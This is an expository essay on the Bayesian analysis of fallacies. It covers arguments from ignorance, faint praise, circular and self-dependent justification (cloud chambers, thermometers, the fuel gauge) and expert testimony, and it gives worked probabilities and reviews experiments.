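Pragma-dialecticians place the fault at the end of a discussion. *Conceptualizing fallacies* explains that one of their rules requires a speaker who fails to defend a standpoint to withdraw it. An opponent breaks the rule by treating that failure as proof of the opposite standpoint, as if every discussion had to end with a winner. If Ana can't show that the footbridge is unsafe, Ben may ask her to drop the claim, but he hasn't shown that the bridge is safe.

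The rule is good advice if Ana has only glanced at the bridge. If she is an engineer who spent a week looking for cracks, her failure to find any is good evidence that Ben is right, but the rule is the same in both cases. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst say that a hypothesis which survives testing isn't a counterexample to the rule, because the scientist concludes only that nobody has shown the hypothesis to be false. But a regulator has to judge whether a drug is safe, and needs to know how strongly the failed attempts to find harm support the conclusion that it is.

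Walton thinks that arguments from missing evidence are often reasonable when we can add the premise "if it were true, we would have found evidence". He used this premise to defend the inference that the fungicide quintozene is harmless to humans because tests never showed harm. The premise also helps explain what was wrong with the McCarthy hearings, in which people were accused of being Communists because nothing in their files disproved it. Hardly anybody's file contains such a disproof, so its absence has a likelihood ratio near 1.

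In other cases Walton appeals to consequences. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded should treat it as loaded. *Conceptualizing fallacies* criticizes him for moving between the two tests without a rule for when each applies. Decision theory supplies one, because it takes the probability and the harm as separate inputs. If there is a 0.02 chance that the gun is loaded, and careless handling of a loaded gun does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of carelessness is 20 units. The inconvenience of taking care might be 1 unit. The careful person doesn't believe that the gun is loaded. Hinton likewise says that we infer only that it might be.

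Legal presumptions also concern what to do. Textbooks often call the courtroom an exception to the fallacy, since a court presumes a defendant innocent until proven guilty. Gerald Massey, quoted in *Arguments from Ignorance and the Presumption of Ignorance*, objected that this confuses legal innocence with actual innocence. A juror who thinks the defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should still acquit, but needn't change that estimate. In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) similarly distinguish courts, which have to make practical decisions, from discussions, in which people often want only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief and needn't reach a threshold such as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

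*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that a purely epistemic account can't explain why some arguments from ignorance are good even when the evidence may be incomplete. If the cases in question are treating a gun as loaded until it is known to be unloaded and a defendant as innocent until proven guilty, the objection holds against Bayes' theorem alone. Adding utilities answers it, but only by accepting that these arguments support an action rather than a belief.

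### Experiments on negative evidence

In the 2004 experiment, Oaksford and Hahn had participants rate arguments in dialogues on two topics. The evidence came from either one test or 50, and the character who heard it began with a weak or a strong belief. Participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, 50 tests more convincing than one, and arguments more convincing when the character already leaned towards the conclusion. All three results fit the Bayesian account. But the researchers conceded that participants would find it hard to ignore a contrast between one test and 50, and that lines such as "I weakly believe that this drug has no side effects" were stilted.

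They therefore made the 2005 experiment, which had 73 participants, more natural. Its dialogues were about public issues, such as privatising transport and the dangers of cloning. In the transport dialogue, the reliable source was a newspaper interview with members of a research body, and the unreliable one was a television interview with passers-by. The source made by far the largest difference, as these average ratings from 0 to 10 show.

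| Factor | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reliable, 5.58 | Unreliable, 3.21 |
| Type of argument | Positive, 4.53 | Negative, 4.27 |
| Character's earlier belief | "Fairly convinced", 4.47 | "Sort of believed", 4.32 |

Some of the negative arguments in this experiment were not arguments from ignorance. Reporting that privatisation is not beneficial gives evidence against it, which differs from finding no evidence for it. Each participant also rated all 32 versions, so some may have noticed what the researchers were varying.

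The second 2005 experiment, with 72 participants, tested epistemic closure directly. It used four records: a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. For each record the researchers wrote four arguments. With the archive and the secret treaty they were:

- The paper says that the treaty exists, so it exists.
- The paper doesn't say that the treaty doesn't exist, so it exists.
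- The paper says that the treaty doesn't exist, so it doesn't.
- The paper doesn't say that the treaty exists, so it doesn't.

The second argument has the structure of the ghost argument. Each participant saw one argument about each record, and a different structure each time.

Arguments with the ghost structure averaged 3.36 out of 10. This was reliably above zero, but a few generous raters would be enough to produce that result. The differences between records are more informative. For the library, the ghost structure averaged 6.16, compared with 4.0 for inferring that a book is missing because the catalogue doesn't say it is there. The ghost structure scored lower than the other inference for the timetable and the hospital notes, and the two did not differ significantly for the newspaper archive.

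The three-valued formula can explain the timetable result. A timetable lists the stations where a train stops, not those it passes through. If it doesn't say that a train skips Hatfield, that is therefore no evidence that the train stops there. The explanation would be stronger if the researchers had asked participants how complete they thought each record was. Instead, they chose the four records to vary in completeness and interpreted the ratings on that basis.

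### Faint praise

Suppose a maths teacher writes a reference for a student who wants to study mathematics, and says only that he is punctual. The reader will probably think less of the student. This looks impossible in Bayesian terms, because punctuality is hardly evidence against mathematical ability. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, explain the effect as a hidden argument from ignorance. The reader expects a maths teacher to mention a talent for maths, so she lowers her opinion of the student when the teacher doesn't.

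Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher would omit the student's mathematical ability 20% of the time if he were good at mathematics and 50% of the time if he weren't. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which lowers a reader's probability that he is good from 0.58 to 0.36. A personal tutor who hardly knows the student might omit it 80% of the time if he were good and 85% if he weren't, and the reader's probability would fall only to 0.57.

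Harris and his co-authors tested this on 95 undergraduates, who read a university application from "James Driver" and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him to study mathematics. They then read a reference and rated him again. One group read a weak reference from his maths teacher, saying he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Another read the same words from a tutor who saw him once a term. The third read a glowing account of his mathematics from the teacher, followed by the weak reference.

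The teacher's weak reference lowered James's ratings, but the tutor's had no reliable effect. When the glowing account came first, the line about punctuality raised his ratings, even though they already averaged 77.5. This is evidence against models in which people average each new item with their current opinion, because averaging a weak item with a high opinion should lower that opinion.

Participants also estimated how likely the referee was to call James a good mathematician, call him a poor one, or say nothing about his ability, first supposing that James was good and then that he wasn't. Harris and colleagues put these estimates into Bayes' theorem and compared the results with the participants' ratings. The correlation was .43, and the model had no adjustable parameters.

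That correlation is respectable for individual answers, which are always noisy, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. The theorem also needs a prior, presumably each person's first rating, so some correlation would appear even if people had barely reacted to the reference. The estimates were about whether James was a good mathematician, while the ratings were about whether he should get a place. The researchers present the fit as an indication of what the model could do, not as direct evidence.

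In 2002, Craig McKenzie and colleagues proposed another explanation for effects like this: listeners expect a one-sided speaker's argument to have a minimum acceptable strength, and lean the other way if it falls short. Harris and his co-authors prefer their own account because it requires nothing beyond Bayes' theorem. The two theories may be similar, though, since a listener who thinks "if that's the best they can do, the case must be poor" is also reasoning from the arguments she didn't hear.

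### Results that would count against the Bayesian reading

A simple preference for positive statements would explain some of these findings as well as Bayes' theorem does. In the 72-participant experiment, people rated a positive report above both kinds of negative evidence for every record. A better test would use a trial with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.7, the reverse of the usual pattern. People with a prior of 0.5 should then be 87.5% sure that the drug is not toxic after a clean result, but only 75% sure that it is toxic after a positive report. If people who knew these figures still found the positive report more convincing, the Bayesian account would be wrong about why they prefer positive evidence.

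A similar test could use the picnic example. Ratings should rise as more of the staff reply. If they stayed flat, that would show that people ignore how complete a record is.

A test using faint praise might also separate the Bayesian account from McKenzie's. Suppose a referee is notorious for mentioning only faults, and says nothing about mathematical ability for 90% of students who are good at mathematics and 40% of those who are poor at it. If his reference for James says only that he is punctual, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and should raise a reader's probability that James is good at mathematics from 0.58 to 0.76. If readers lowered their estimate instead, they would be reacting to the weakness of the praise, whatever the referee's reasons for leaving out the rest.

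## Whether a circular argument can give a reason to believe

An argument from ignorance at least relies on a search that somebody made or could have made. A circular argument seems to rely on nothing except its own conclusion. But people use the word "circular" for three different things:

- **Restatement.** The premise repeats the conclusion, as in "God exists, because God exists".
- **Begging the question.** The premise is a separate claim, but the doubter has no reason to grant it unless she already accepts the conclusion.
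- **Self-dependent justification.** The arguer cites a real observation, but interprets it by relying on the claim it is meant to support. "Electrons exist, because we can see the tracks they leave in a cloud chamber" is an example.

Bayesians agree with the textbooks about restatement. They disagree about self-dependent justification, which Hahn and Oaksford consider common in science and often reasonable.

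### Restating the conclusion

Whately's speaker on free speech gave a valid argument, and Colwell (1989) notes in *God, The Bible and Circularity* that every circular argument is valid. *Circular Arguments Analysis* (2006) points out that "P, therefore P" is not a fallacy by Hamblin's definition, which requires a fallacy to be invalid, even though something is plainly wrong with the argument.

Jeffrey's rule, which gives the new probability of a claim when a listener's confidence in a reason changes, shows what is wrong. If the reason R and the claim C are the same, then P(C|R) is 1 and P(C|¬R) is 0. The rule becomes

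new P(C) = 1 × new P(C) + 0 × new P(¬C) = new P(C)

Every value of P(C) satisfies this equation, so the argument gives a listener who starts at 0.3 no reason to change her belief. Her beliefs are consistent at 0.3, and logic requires only that they be consistent at any one moment. But people argue to change beliefs over time, and *Rational argument, rational inference* uses this difference to explain how an argument can be valid but useless.

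On a probabilistic account, anything that raises the probability of a claim is evidence for it. Learning P would raise the probability of P to 1, so every true proposition counts as evidence for itself. *Everything Is Self-Evident* (Diggin 2021) defends this surprising result, but it doesn't show that restating a claim supports it. Someone who hears "God exists, because God exists" has learned that a speaker said those words, not that God exists. If believers would be just as likely to say them whether or not God existed, the likelihood ratio is 1. It could even fall below 1 if the listener expected a better argument, as when a maths teacher praises only a student's punctuality.

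The fault can be described more exactly in mathematics. Suppose a student has to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and assumes in the first step that they are. *Que révèle l'activité de validation de démonstration circulaire sur la compréhension* (2026), a French paper on checking circular proofs, notes that every step may be correct. The student has proved that if a triangle is isosceles and its base angles are equal, then its base angles are equal. This is true of any triangle, but it isn't what the student had to prove. A checker who looked only at the steps would find no mistake.

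### Assuming what the doubter won't grant

Few people argue by simply repeating the conclusion as a premise. More often, the premise entails the conclusion without being identical to it. This can't be a fault by itself, because the premises of every valid argument entail the conclusion. Edwards (1998), in *Pathological Circularity*, accepts that all good arguments are circular in this weak sense. He says the fallacy is to assume something that the audience can't accept without further argument.

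Ana's two possible reasons for calling the footbridge unsafe show the difference. Suppose Ben gives "the bridge is unsafe" a probability of 0.1. Both "nobody can cross it safely" and "its main beam has cracked right through" entail that the bridge is unsafe, so if his beliefs are coherent he gives neither more than 0.1. But he can look at the beam. If he sees the crack and raises his confidence in it to 0.95, his probability that the bridge is unsafe must rise to at least 0.95. He has no comparable way to check that nobody can cross safely, except by finding out whether the bridge is safe.

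So a premise begs the question for a listener whose only reason to accept it depends on the conclusion. A reader who has independent grounds for trusting the Bible on other subjects could learn something about God from it, but a reader who trusts it only because they believe God wrote it could not.

### Tracks in a cloud chamber

Self-dependent justification looks like begging the question, because a physicist can read the tracks as signs of electrons only if electrons exist. Hahn, Oaksford and Corner (2005), in *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength*, use a Bayesian analysis to show when reasoning of this kind is good and when it is bad. The analysis treats the observation, its interpretation and the theory as separate variables:

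- H is the theory, that electrons exist.
- I is the interpretation, that electrons are passing through this chamber.
- e is the observation, that tracks appear.

The physicist is certain of e, but not of H or I. If the theory affects the tracks only through the interpretation, then

P(e|H) = P(e|I) × P(I|H) + P(e|¬I) × P(¬I|H)

If the theory is false, the interpretation is false too, so P(e|¬H) = P(e|¬I). The table compares the electron argument with the Bible argument, using invented numbers. In the Bible argument, H is that God exists, I is that God inspired the book, and e is that there is a book whose followers call it the word of God.

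| | Electrons | God and the Bible |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation, if the theory is true: P(I\|H) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Observation, if the interpretation is true: P(e\|I) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Observation, if the interpretation is false: P(e\|¬I) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.74/0.1 = 7.4 | 0.93/0.9 = 1.03 |
| Posterior from a prior of 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The two arguments have the same structure and the same prior, so neither can explain the difference, which comes mainly from the third row. People have written many holy books, most of which can't be the word of God if one of them is, so such a book would probably exist even if God did not. Tracks are harder to explain without electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Experiment in Physics* quotes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who wrote that if there were no electrons in the chamber she would not know why the tracks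 were there. But scientists once had good reasons to believe in phlogiston, as the entry points out, so the table allows a 0.1 chance that some unknown cause would produce the tracks if there were no electrons.

A believer might put the probability that such a book would exist without divine inspiration at 0.1, which would raise the likelihood ratio for God to 3.7. The two sides would then disagree about how religious texts come to exist, which they can investigate, rather than about whether the argument is circular.

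Observing the tracks also raises the probability of the interpretation, from 0.16 to 0.63. The theory and the interpretation each make the other more credible, but the increase in both comes from the tracks. Hahn and Oaksford argue that this reasoning looks hopelessly circular on an account that only lets people accept or reject a statement. A physicist who accepted "these are electron tracks" as true at a probability of 0.63 would have assumed that electrons exist.

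She would also be wrong to repeat the argument. Having reached a probability of 0.65 for electrons, she might reason that the tracks are now more likely to be electron tracks and so support the theory more strongly. Counting the same tracks as evidence a second time would raise the probability to 0.93, and a third time to 0.99, with no new observation.

Researchers can make a similar mistake with data when they use the same measurements to choose what to study and to measure it. Suppose a team tests 100 brain regions for a link with some personality trait, picks a region that passes, and reports the link there. If no region has a real link and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass 99.4% of the time. The team is then nearly certain to report a link whether or not a real one exists. Hahn (2011), in *The problem of circularity in evidence, argument, and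 explanation*, reviews several such complaints about psychological research and asks whether circularity is the underlying problem. In this example, the problem is easier to describe without circularity, by saying that the report has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

Philosophers often assume that scientists assess evidence independently of the theories that explain it, since anything else would seem circular. Samuel Schindler argues that scientists did not do so in some of their best achievements. In the cloud chamber model, a scientist could legitimately use a theory to assess the evidence it explains, as long as she stays uncertain about the interpretation and counts each observation once.

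### Instruments that vouch for themselves

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji argued in 2000 that a source's own reports can support the claim that the source is reliable. They do so if an unreliable source would have been less likely to give the same reports. A stranger's oath that he is honest gives little support, because a dishonest stranger would probably swear the same thing.

Suppose someone finds a thermometer that shows whole numbers from 1 to 10. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it is sound, meaning that it always shows the right number, and a 0.5 probability that it shows numbers at random. She has no idea how warm the water in front of her is. She dips the thermometer in twice, with the water at the same temperature, and gets the same number both times. A sound thermometer was certain to do this, while a random one had a 1 in 10 chance. The likelihood ratio is 10, so her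 probability that the thermometer is sound rises to 10/11, or about 0.91.

She learned only that the thermometer's two readings agreed, when they could have differed. She didn't compare the thermometer with anything else or need to assume that either reading was right. The result depends heavily on how she thinks thermometers fail.

| Evidence | Probability if sound | Probability if not sound | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from 0.5 |
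|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label, "I am reliable", that the maker prints on every thermometer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Same number twice; faulty ones are random | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Same number twice; half the faulty ones are random and half are stuck on one number | 1 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Same number twice; all faulty ones are stuck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

If half the faulty thermometers are stuck, no number of further dips in the same water can raise her probability that the thermometer is sound above 0.67, because a stuck thermometer repeats its reading just as a sound one does. She would do better to heat the water. Suppose both earlier readings were 5 and the thermometer now shows a higher number. A stuck thermometer couldn't do that and a random one would do it half the time, so her probability rises from 0.65 to 0.98. But she is now relying on her own knowledge that a flame makes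 water hotter.

### The fuel gauge and the self-declared knight

Many epistemologists think that checking a source against itself, which they call bootstrapping, can't justify anyone in trusting it. The standard example comes from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne has a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but no reason to believe that it is reliable, and no other way to know how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "1/4", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and infers that it is reliable.

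Barnett (2013), in *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?*, distinguishes epistemic circularity from self-verification, in which a source vouches for itself directly. In his example, Raymond visits an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves answer them incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and believes him when he says yes.

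Both procedures also fail in the Bayesian model. A knight would truthfully say yes, and a knave would falsely say yes. A fool would say yes half the time. If Raymond began with a probability of 1/3 for each type, "yes" raises the probability of a knight only to 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.4. This small gain comes from making a fool less likely, and the answer can't help him tell a knight from a knave. He could do that by asking whether two and two make four, since a knight would say yes and a knave would say no.

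Roxanne's check could not have failed, because she took the fuel level from the gauge she was checking. She was certain to find ten matches out of ten whether or not the gauge was sound, so the matches have a likelihood ratio of 1.

There is more disagreement about why she went wrong. Barnett sets out the problem as a chain of steps:

1. Roxanne is justified in believing on the first day that the tank is full.
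2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was right that day.
3. If so, and likewise for the other days, she is justified in believing that it made no mistakes in ten days.
4. If so, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.

Anyone who accepts step 1 but not the conclusion has to reject a later step. Rejecting step 2 is hard, because the gauge's reading and the full tank together entail that the gauge was right. One could object that she can't infer this from her belief about the tank, just as someone who sees a red wall can't conclude from its looking red that it isn't a white wall under red light. But Barnett points out that she would still need some justification for believing that the gauge was right. Otherwise, she would be justified in believing a claim while doubting something she can see must follow from it.

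His own solution is to reject step 1, with qualifications. If Roxanne has no prior reason to think the gauge reliable, she isn't justified in believing its reading about anything, including the fuel. On this view, her mistake is to trust the gauge at all, and using a questionable source to check itself is no worse than using it to check anything else.

The Bayesian model gives a slightly different answer. Suppose the gauge has ten marks, and Roxanne thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it is sound and a 0.5 probability that its readings are random. She also considers every fuel level equally likely each day, whatever the gauge showed before. When it reads "full", her probability that the tank is full rises from 0.1 to 0.55. Her probability that the gauge is right was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 before she looked, and looking doesn't change it. Her probability that it was right on all ten days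 is almost exactly 0.5, the same as her probability that it is sound.

So the reading is good evidence about the fuel, with a likelihood ratio of 11, but no evidence about the gauge. That counts against Barnett's claim that the two cases don't differ, though he could reply that 0.55 is too low for Roxanne to believe that the tank is full. His view of the conclusion does fit the model, in which she can be confident that the gauge made no mistakes in ten days only if she was about equally confident in it on the first morning.

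### What the model brings in from outside

Comparing readings gave evidence to the thermometer's owner but not to Roxanne, because the owner knew that the water had stayed at the same temperature. Roxanne could gain evidence too if she knew that she hadn't refuelled, because the level could then only stay the same or fall. A random gauge with ten marks would go ten days without showing a rise only about one time in 108,000, though a gauge stuck on one mark would never show one. But in Barnett's version of the story, Roxanne can't remember whether she filled the tank.

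A critic can therefore object that the Bayesian model gets its results from unstated assumptions that don't depend on the source. The owner knows that the water hasn't changed, and the physicist has some idea what else could make tracks. The arguments need these assumptions to give any support, but they aren't really circular once the assumptions are included.

The objection is right that the loop itself adds no support in any of these examples. If the owner knew nothing about how temperatures behave, two matching readings would tell her very little. But the analysis is still useful because, according to *Circular Justifications* (Brown 2022), people commonly reject a justification out of hand once it turns out to be circular. A critic who did this to the cloud chamber argument would disregard a likelihood ratio of 7.4.

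It is harder to say what justifies the outside assumptions. The owner knows the water hasn't changed because she can see that nobody has touched it and remembers the last minute, so she relies on sight and memory. If someone asked why she trusts those, she would probably have to use them to answer. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined whether we can be justified in accepting that a source of belief is reliable despite this kind of circularity, and reached mixed but mostly optimistic results. James Van Cleve has argued that we may have to accept some bootstrapping, because the alternative is an implausible scepticism. Macdonald (2021), in a thesis also called *Epistemic Circularity*, finds that a prominent argument for the view that our most basic sources can only be justified circularly isn't decisive.

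Bayes' theorem can't settle this, because it applies only to someone who already has probabilities. It can show that someone who gives her memory a 0.9 chance of being sound should raise or lower that figure as her memories fit together or clash, but it doesn't give a starting figure to someone with no opinion about her memory.

### How people judge circular arguments

In 2002 the psychologist Lance Rips tested which features lead people to call an argument circular. The three he considered were whether a speaker repeats an earlier claim, whether the repetition comes within the same line of justification, and whether the claim rests on something both parties have already agreed on.

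Suppose Ana says that a footbridge is unsafe because its bolts are loose, and that its bolts must be loose because the bridge is unsafe. Her argument is circular because she uses her claim to support itself. If she instead gave two separate reasons and restated her claim between them, she would be repeating it without arguing in a circle. And if Ben had agreed from the start that the bridge was unsafe, she could fairly use that to support her guess about the bolts.

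Rips found that people's judgments of circularity depended heavily on repetition and on the claim's place in the argument, and only minimally on whether the parties had agreed on the claim. So people recognise circular arguments mainly by their structure. That is a sensible way to use the word "circular", but a poor guide to whether an argument gives a reason to believe its conclusion, which depends on whether the listener has other grounds for the premise.

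In 2007, Hahn and Oaksford tested whether the factors in the Bayesian account affect how strong people find circular arguments, arguments from ignorance and slippery slopes. They took their results as support for extending the account to everyday argument. The cloud chamber model, for instance, predicts that people should find a self-dependent argument weaker when the evidence has another likely explanation. Someone who rejected every circular argument because of its form would give it the same low rating with or without that explanation.

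Even young children can tell a circular reason from a good one. *Three-year-olds show greater suspicion of circular arguments than adults* (Jarrett, 2014) reports an experiment by Hugo Mercier, Stéphane Bernard and Fabrice Clément with 84 children aged three to five and a group of adults. In three illustrated stories, a girl was looking for her dog. One character told her which way it had gone "because I've seen him go in this direction". Another pointed her the opposite way "because he went in this direction". All age groups more often believed the character who had seen the dog.

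This is the right preference on any account, because someone who saw the dog is more likely to point the right way than someone who has given no sign of knowing. But some four- and five-year-olds and some adults chose the circular reason in all three stories, though no three-year-olds did. A participant who guessed would choose it all three times one time in eight, so a small minority doing so isn't strong evidence of a real preference.

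A second task tested the preference more directly. One character said where a cat had gone and gave a circular reason, and the other said only where it had gone. The three-year-olds trusted the two equally, which is correct judging only by what was said. Many of the four- and five-year-olds consistently trusted the character who gave the circular reason.

Mercier and his colleagues suggest that older children take a circular reason as a sign of authority, as if the speaker meant "this is so because I say so". Whether that is a mistake depends on whether people who know the answer are more likely than others to speak with such assurance. If they are, a listener who trusts the speaker more is responding to evidence about the speaker, even though the reason itself is empty. If they aren't, the assurance is not evidence that the speaker knows, and the listener has been misled.

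## Whether an expert's word is evidence, and how people weigh it

Patients, like the children who trusted an assured speaker, often have to decide how far to believe an answer they can't check. In the rash example, we could give the doctor's word a likelihood ratio of 3 only because we had figures for how often she is right. A real patient has to estimate roughly how likely the doctor is to know the answer and give it honestly, and judge from that how strong her word is as evidence.

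### A model of a source

Bayesians model testimony as a network of three variables: whether the claim is true, whether the source is reliable, and what the source reports. The report depends on the other two, which don't depend on each other. Until the source speaks, learning about one of those two gives a listener no information about the other.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple version in 2003. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts the claim with a fixed probability a, whether or not it is true. The listener's prior probability for the claim is h, and her probability that the source is reliable is r.

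A source can come to assert the claim in two ways. Either the source is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability hr, or the source is unreliable and happens to assert it, which has probability a(1 − r). The probability of hearing the claim is therefore hr + a(1 − r). If the claim is true, a reliable source is certain to assert it and an unreliable one does so with probability a, so the probability that the claim is true and the source asserts it is h(r + a(1 − r)). Dividing by the probability of hearing the claim gives

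P(claim | report) = h(r + a(1 − r)) / [ hr + a(1 − r) ]

P(reliable | report) = hr / [ hr + a(1 − r) ]

Suppose the listener thinks the claim has a 0.3 probability of being true and the source a 0.6 probability of being reliable, and that an unreliable source would assert the claim half the time. If she hears the source assert the claim, three combinations of the claim's truth and the source's reliability remain possible.

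| Source and claim | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source, true claim | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Unreliable source, true claim | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Unreliable source, false claim | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Her belief in the claim rises from 0.3 to 0.63, while her trust in the source falls from 0.6 to 0.47. She now thinks the claim is probably true, but that the person who told her may well have been guessing.

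The odds form makes it easier to see why. The report's likelihood ratio is (r + a(1 − r)) / a(1 − r) for the claim, here 0.8/0.2 = 4, and h/a for the source's reliability, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. So a listener should lose trust in a source when h is less than a, that is, when she thought before the report that the claim was less likely to be true than an unreliable source was to assert it.

Under the formula, a source can report an improbable event without losing trust. For example, a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million possible numbers. The prior probability of that number is one in a million, but so is the chance that a careless newspaper would have printed it. The ratio h/a is therefore 1, and the reader's trust stays at 0.6. Her probability for the number rises from one in a million to 0.6, because a careless newspaper could have printed so many other numbers.

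Hahn and colleagues point out that the reliability variable can drop out of the calculation. A listener who averages over the two kinds of source gets a single likelihood ratio, which is enough to update her belief in the claim by Bayes' theorem. But if she expects to hear from the same source again, she has to keep track of its reliability, because what it says now affects how far she should believe it later.

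### Knowing the truth and telling it

A source's reports can be unreliable because the source doesn't know the truth or doesn't tell it. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) represents these with two variables, expertise and trustworthiness, instead of one for reliability. The two variables come from Walton's scheme for arguments from expert opinion, whose six critical questions appear in *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010). The first two questions are how credible the expert is and whether the claim belongs to the expert's field, and another is whether the expert is personally reliable. The rest are what exactly the expert asserted, whether other experts agree, and what evidence the expert has.

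Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that her car needs new brakes. Suppose also that a competent and honest mechanic says this to 90% of the people who need brakes and 10% of those who don't, while a dishonest one says it to everybody because he sells brakes.

| Who says "you need new brakes" | If she needs them | If she doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest mechanic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
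| Honest neighbour who knows little about cars | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Competent mechanic with a 0.7 chance of being honest | 0.93 | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| Dishonest mechanic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third mechanic's word is much weaker evidence than the first's, although he knows just as much. If he tells the customer that her brakes are fine, however, the doubt about his honesty makes no difference, because a dishonest mechanic would never say so. The likelihood ratio is then 0.63/0.07 = 9 in favour of good brakes. A single figure for his reliability would not show that the customer should discount one of his possible verdicts but not the other.

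Harris and his co-authors ran two experiments in which participants rated how convincing a proposition was after an expert had supported it. The ratings were "broadly consistent" with the values calculated from the network, which is a stronger result than finding that people prefer better experts. Like other tests of this kind, the experiments show only that people's beliefs are consistent with one another. Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues applied a similar model to witnesses in a legal case in *Can a Bayes’ Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*. They treated a witness's trustworthiness and access to accurate information as independent, and in two studies the model fitted people's ratings of guilt well.

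We can use the same arithmetic to calculate when a crowd should outweigh an authority. Six neighbours like the one in the table would outweigh the honest mechanic, provided they formed their opinions independently. Hornikx, Harris and Boekema put the question of crowd against authority to participants in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed*.

### Strong evidence from a doubtful source

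Sources often pass on evidence instead of giving a verdict. A doctor might report a laboratory result, or a friend might say that a study found no side effects. The listener then needs to judge how strong the evidence would be if it were real and how likely the source is to have reported it correctly.

Suppose a source has a 0.6 probability of being reliable, and an unreliable source reports the evidence half the time whether or not it exists. The listener starts with a 0.5 probability that the claim is true. The evidence ranges from a weak test (positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false) to a nearly conclusive one (99% and 1%).

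| Likelihood ratio of the evidence itself | Posterior, fully reliable source | Likelihood ratio as the doubtful source reports it | Posterior, doubtful source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 3.9 | 0.79 |

The doubtful source can't push the ratio above 4 or the posterior above 0.8, however strong the evidence, because there is always a 0.2 chance that an unreliable source would have made the same report anyway. Evidence and source combine by multiplication, not addition. If a better source added a fixed amount to the listener's confidence, the gap between weak and strong evidence would be the same for both sources.

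Hahn and her colleagues tested this in 2009. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. The versions differed in whether there had been one experiment or fifty, and in whether Dave had read about it in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from excitingnews@wowee.com. The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Jimmy should be. They gave higher ratings to the better source and to the larger number of experiments, and particularly high ratings to the two together, as expected if their effects multiply.

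That extra gain was statistically reliable but small. The interaction between source and evidence accounted for about 2% of the variation explained by the two factors and their interaction, so a model that just added the two effects would have predicted the ratings nearly as well.

In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, before and after reading a message about it. The strongest message cited scientific tests in which an ingredient improved athletes' speed by 6%. A weaker one quoted a football team and a tennis player. The weakest praised the drink's bubbles and name. The message came from either an independent consumer watchdog or the wowee.com email.

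Students who read the testimonials changed their minds more when the watchdog supplied them. The source made no reliable difference to the scientific tests or to the bubbles. Hahn and her colleagues take this as support, because in their model a better source can widen or narrow the gap between two messages depending on how convincing the messages already are, but that flexibility also makes the result easier to accommodate. The result for the scientific tests fits the model less well. A spam email's persuasiveness should level off well before a watchdog's, so the two sources should differ when the evidence is strong. With only 20 students per condition, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

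Social psychologists had studied sources for decades using a different theory, the Elaboration Likelihood Model. According to this model, people who care about an issue examine the arguments, while people who don't care may go by cues such as the speaker's prestige. A relevant fact about the source can also add to the force of the arguments. The students had little reason to care about an imaginary energy drink, so under this model they might have been expected to rely on the source and neglect the content, but they used both.

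Doubts about sources may also explain why participants in the poker-chip experiments updated less than Bayes' theorem required. Suppose one bag holds 80% red chips and another 80% blue, and the experimenter draws a red chip from a bag chosen at random. The probability that the chosen bag is the mostly red one should be 0.8. But experimenters usually fixed the draws in advance. A participant who thought there was a 0.3 probability of this, and that a fixed draw was equally likely to be red from either bag, should arrive at only 0.71. Hahn and her colleagues suggest that people were closer to the Bayesian norm than the experiments implied. Testing this would require measuring independently how far participants trusted the experimenter.

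### Attacking the speaker

An *ad hominem* argument, one against the speaker, is the reverse of an appeal to authority. Lillo-Unglaube and colleagues describe three kinds. In the abusive kind, a critic calls the speaker stupid, bad or unreliable. In the circumstantial kind, the critic casts doubt on the speaker's motives. In the *tu quoque* ("you too"), the critic points out that the speaker's words contradict each other or the speaker's own conduct.

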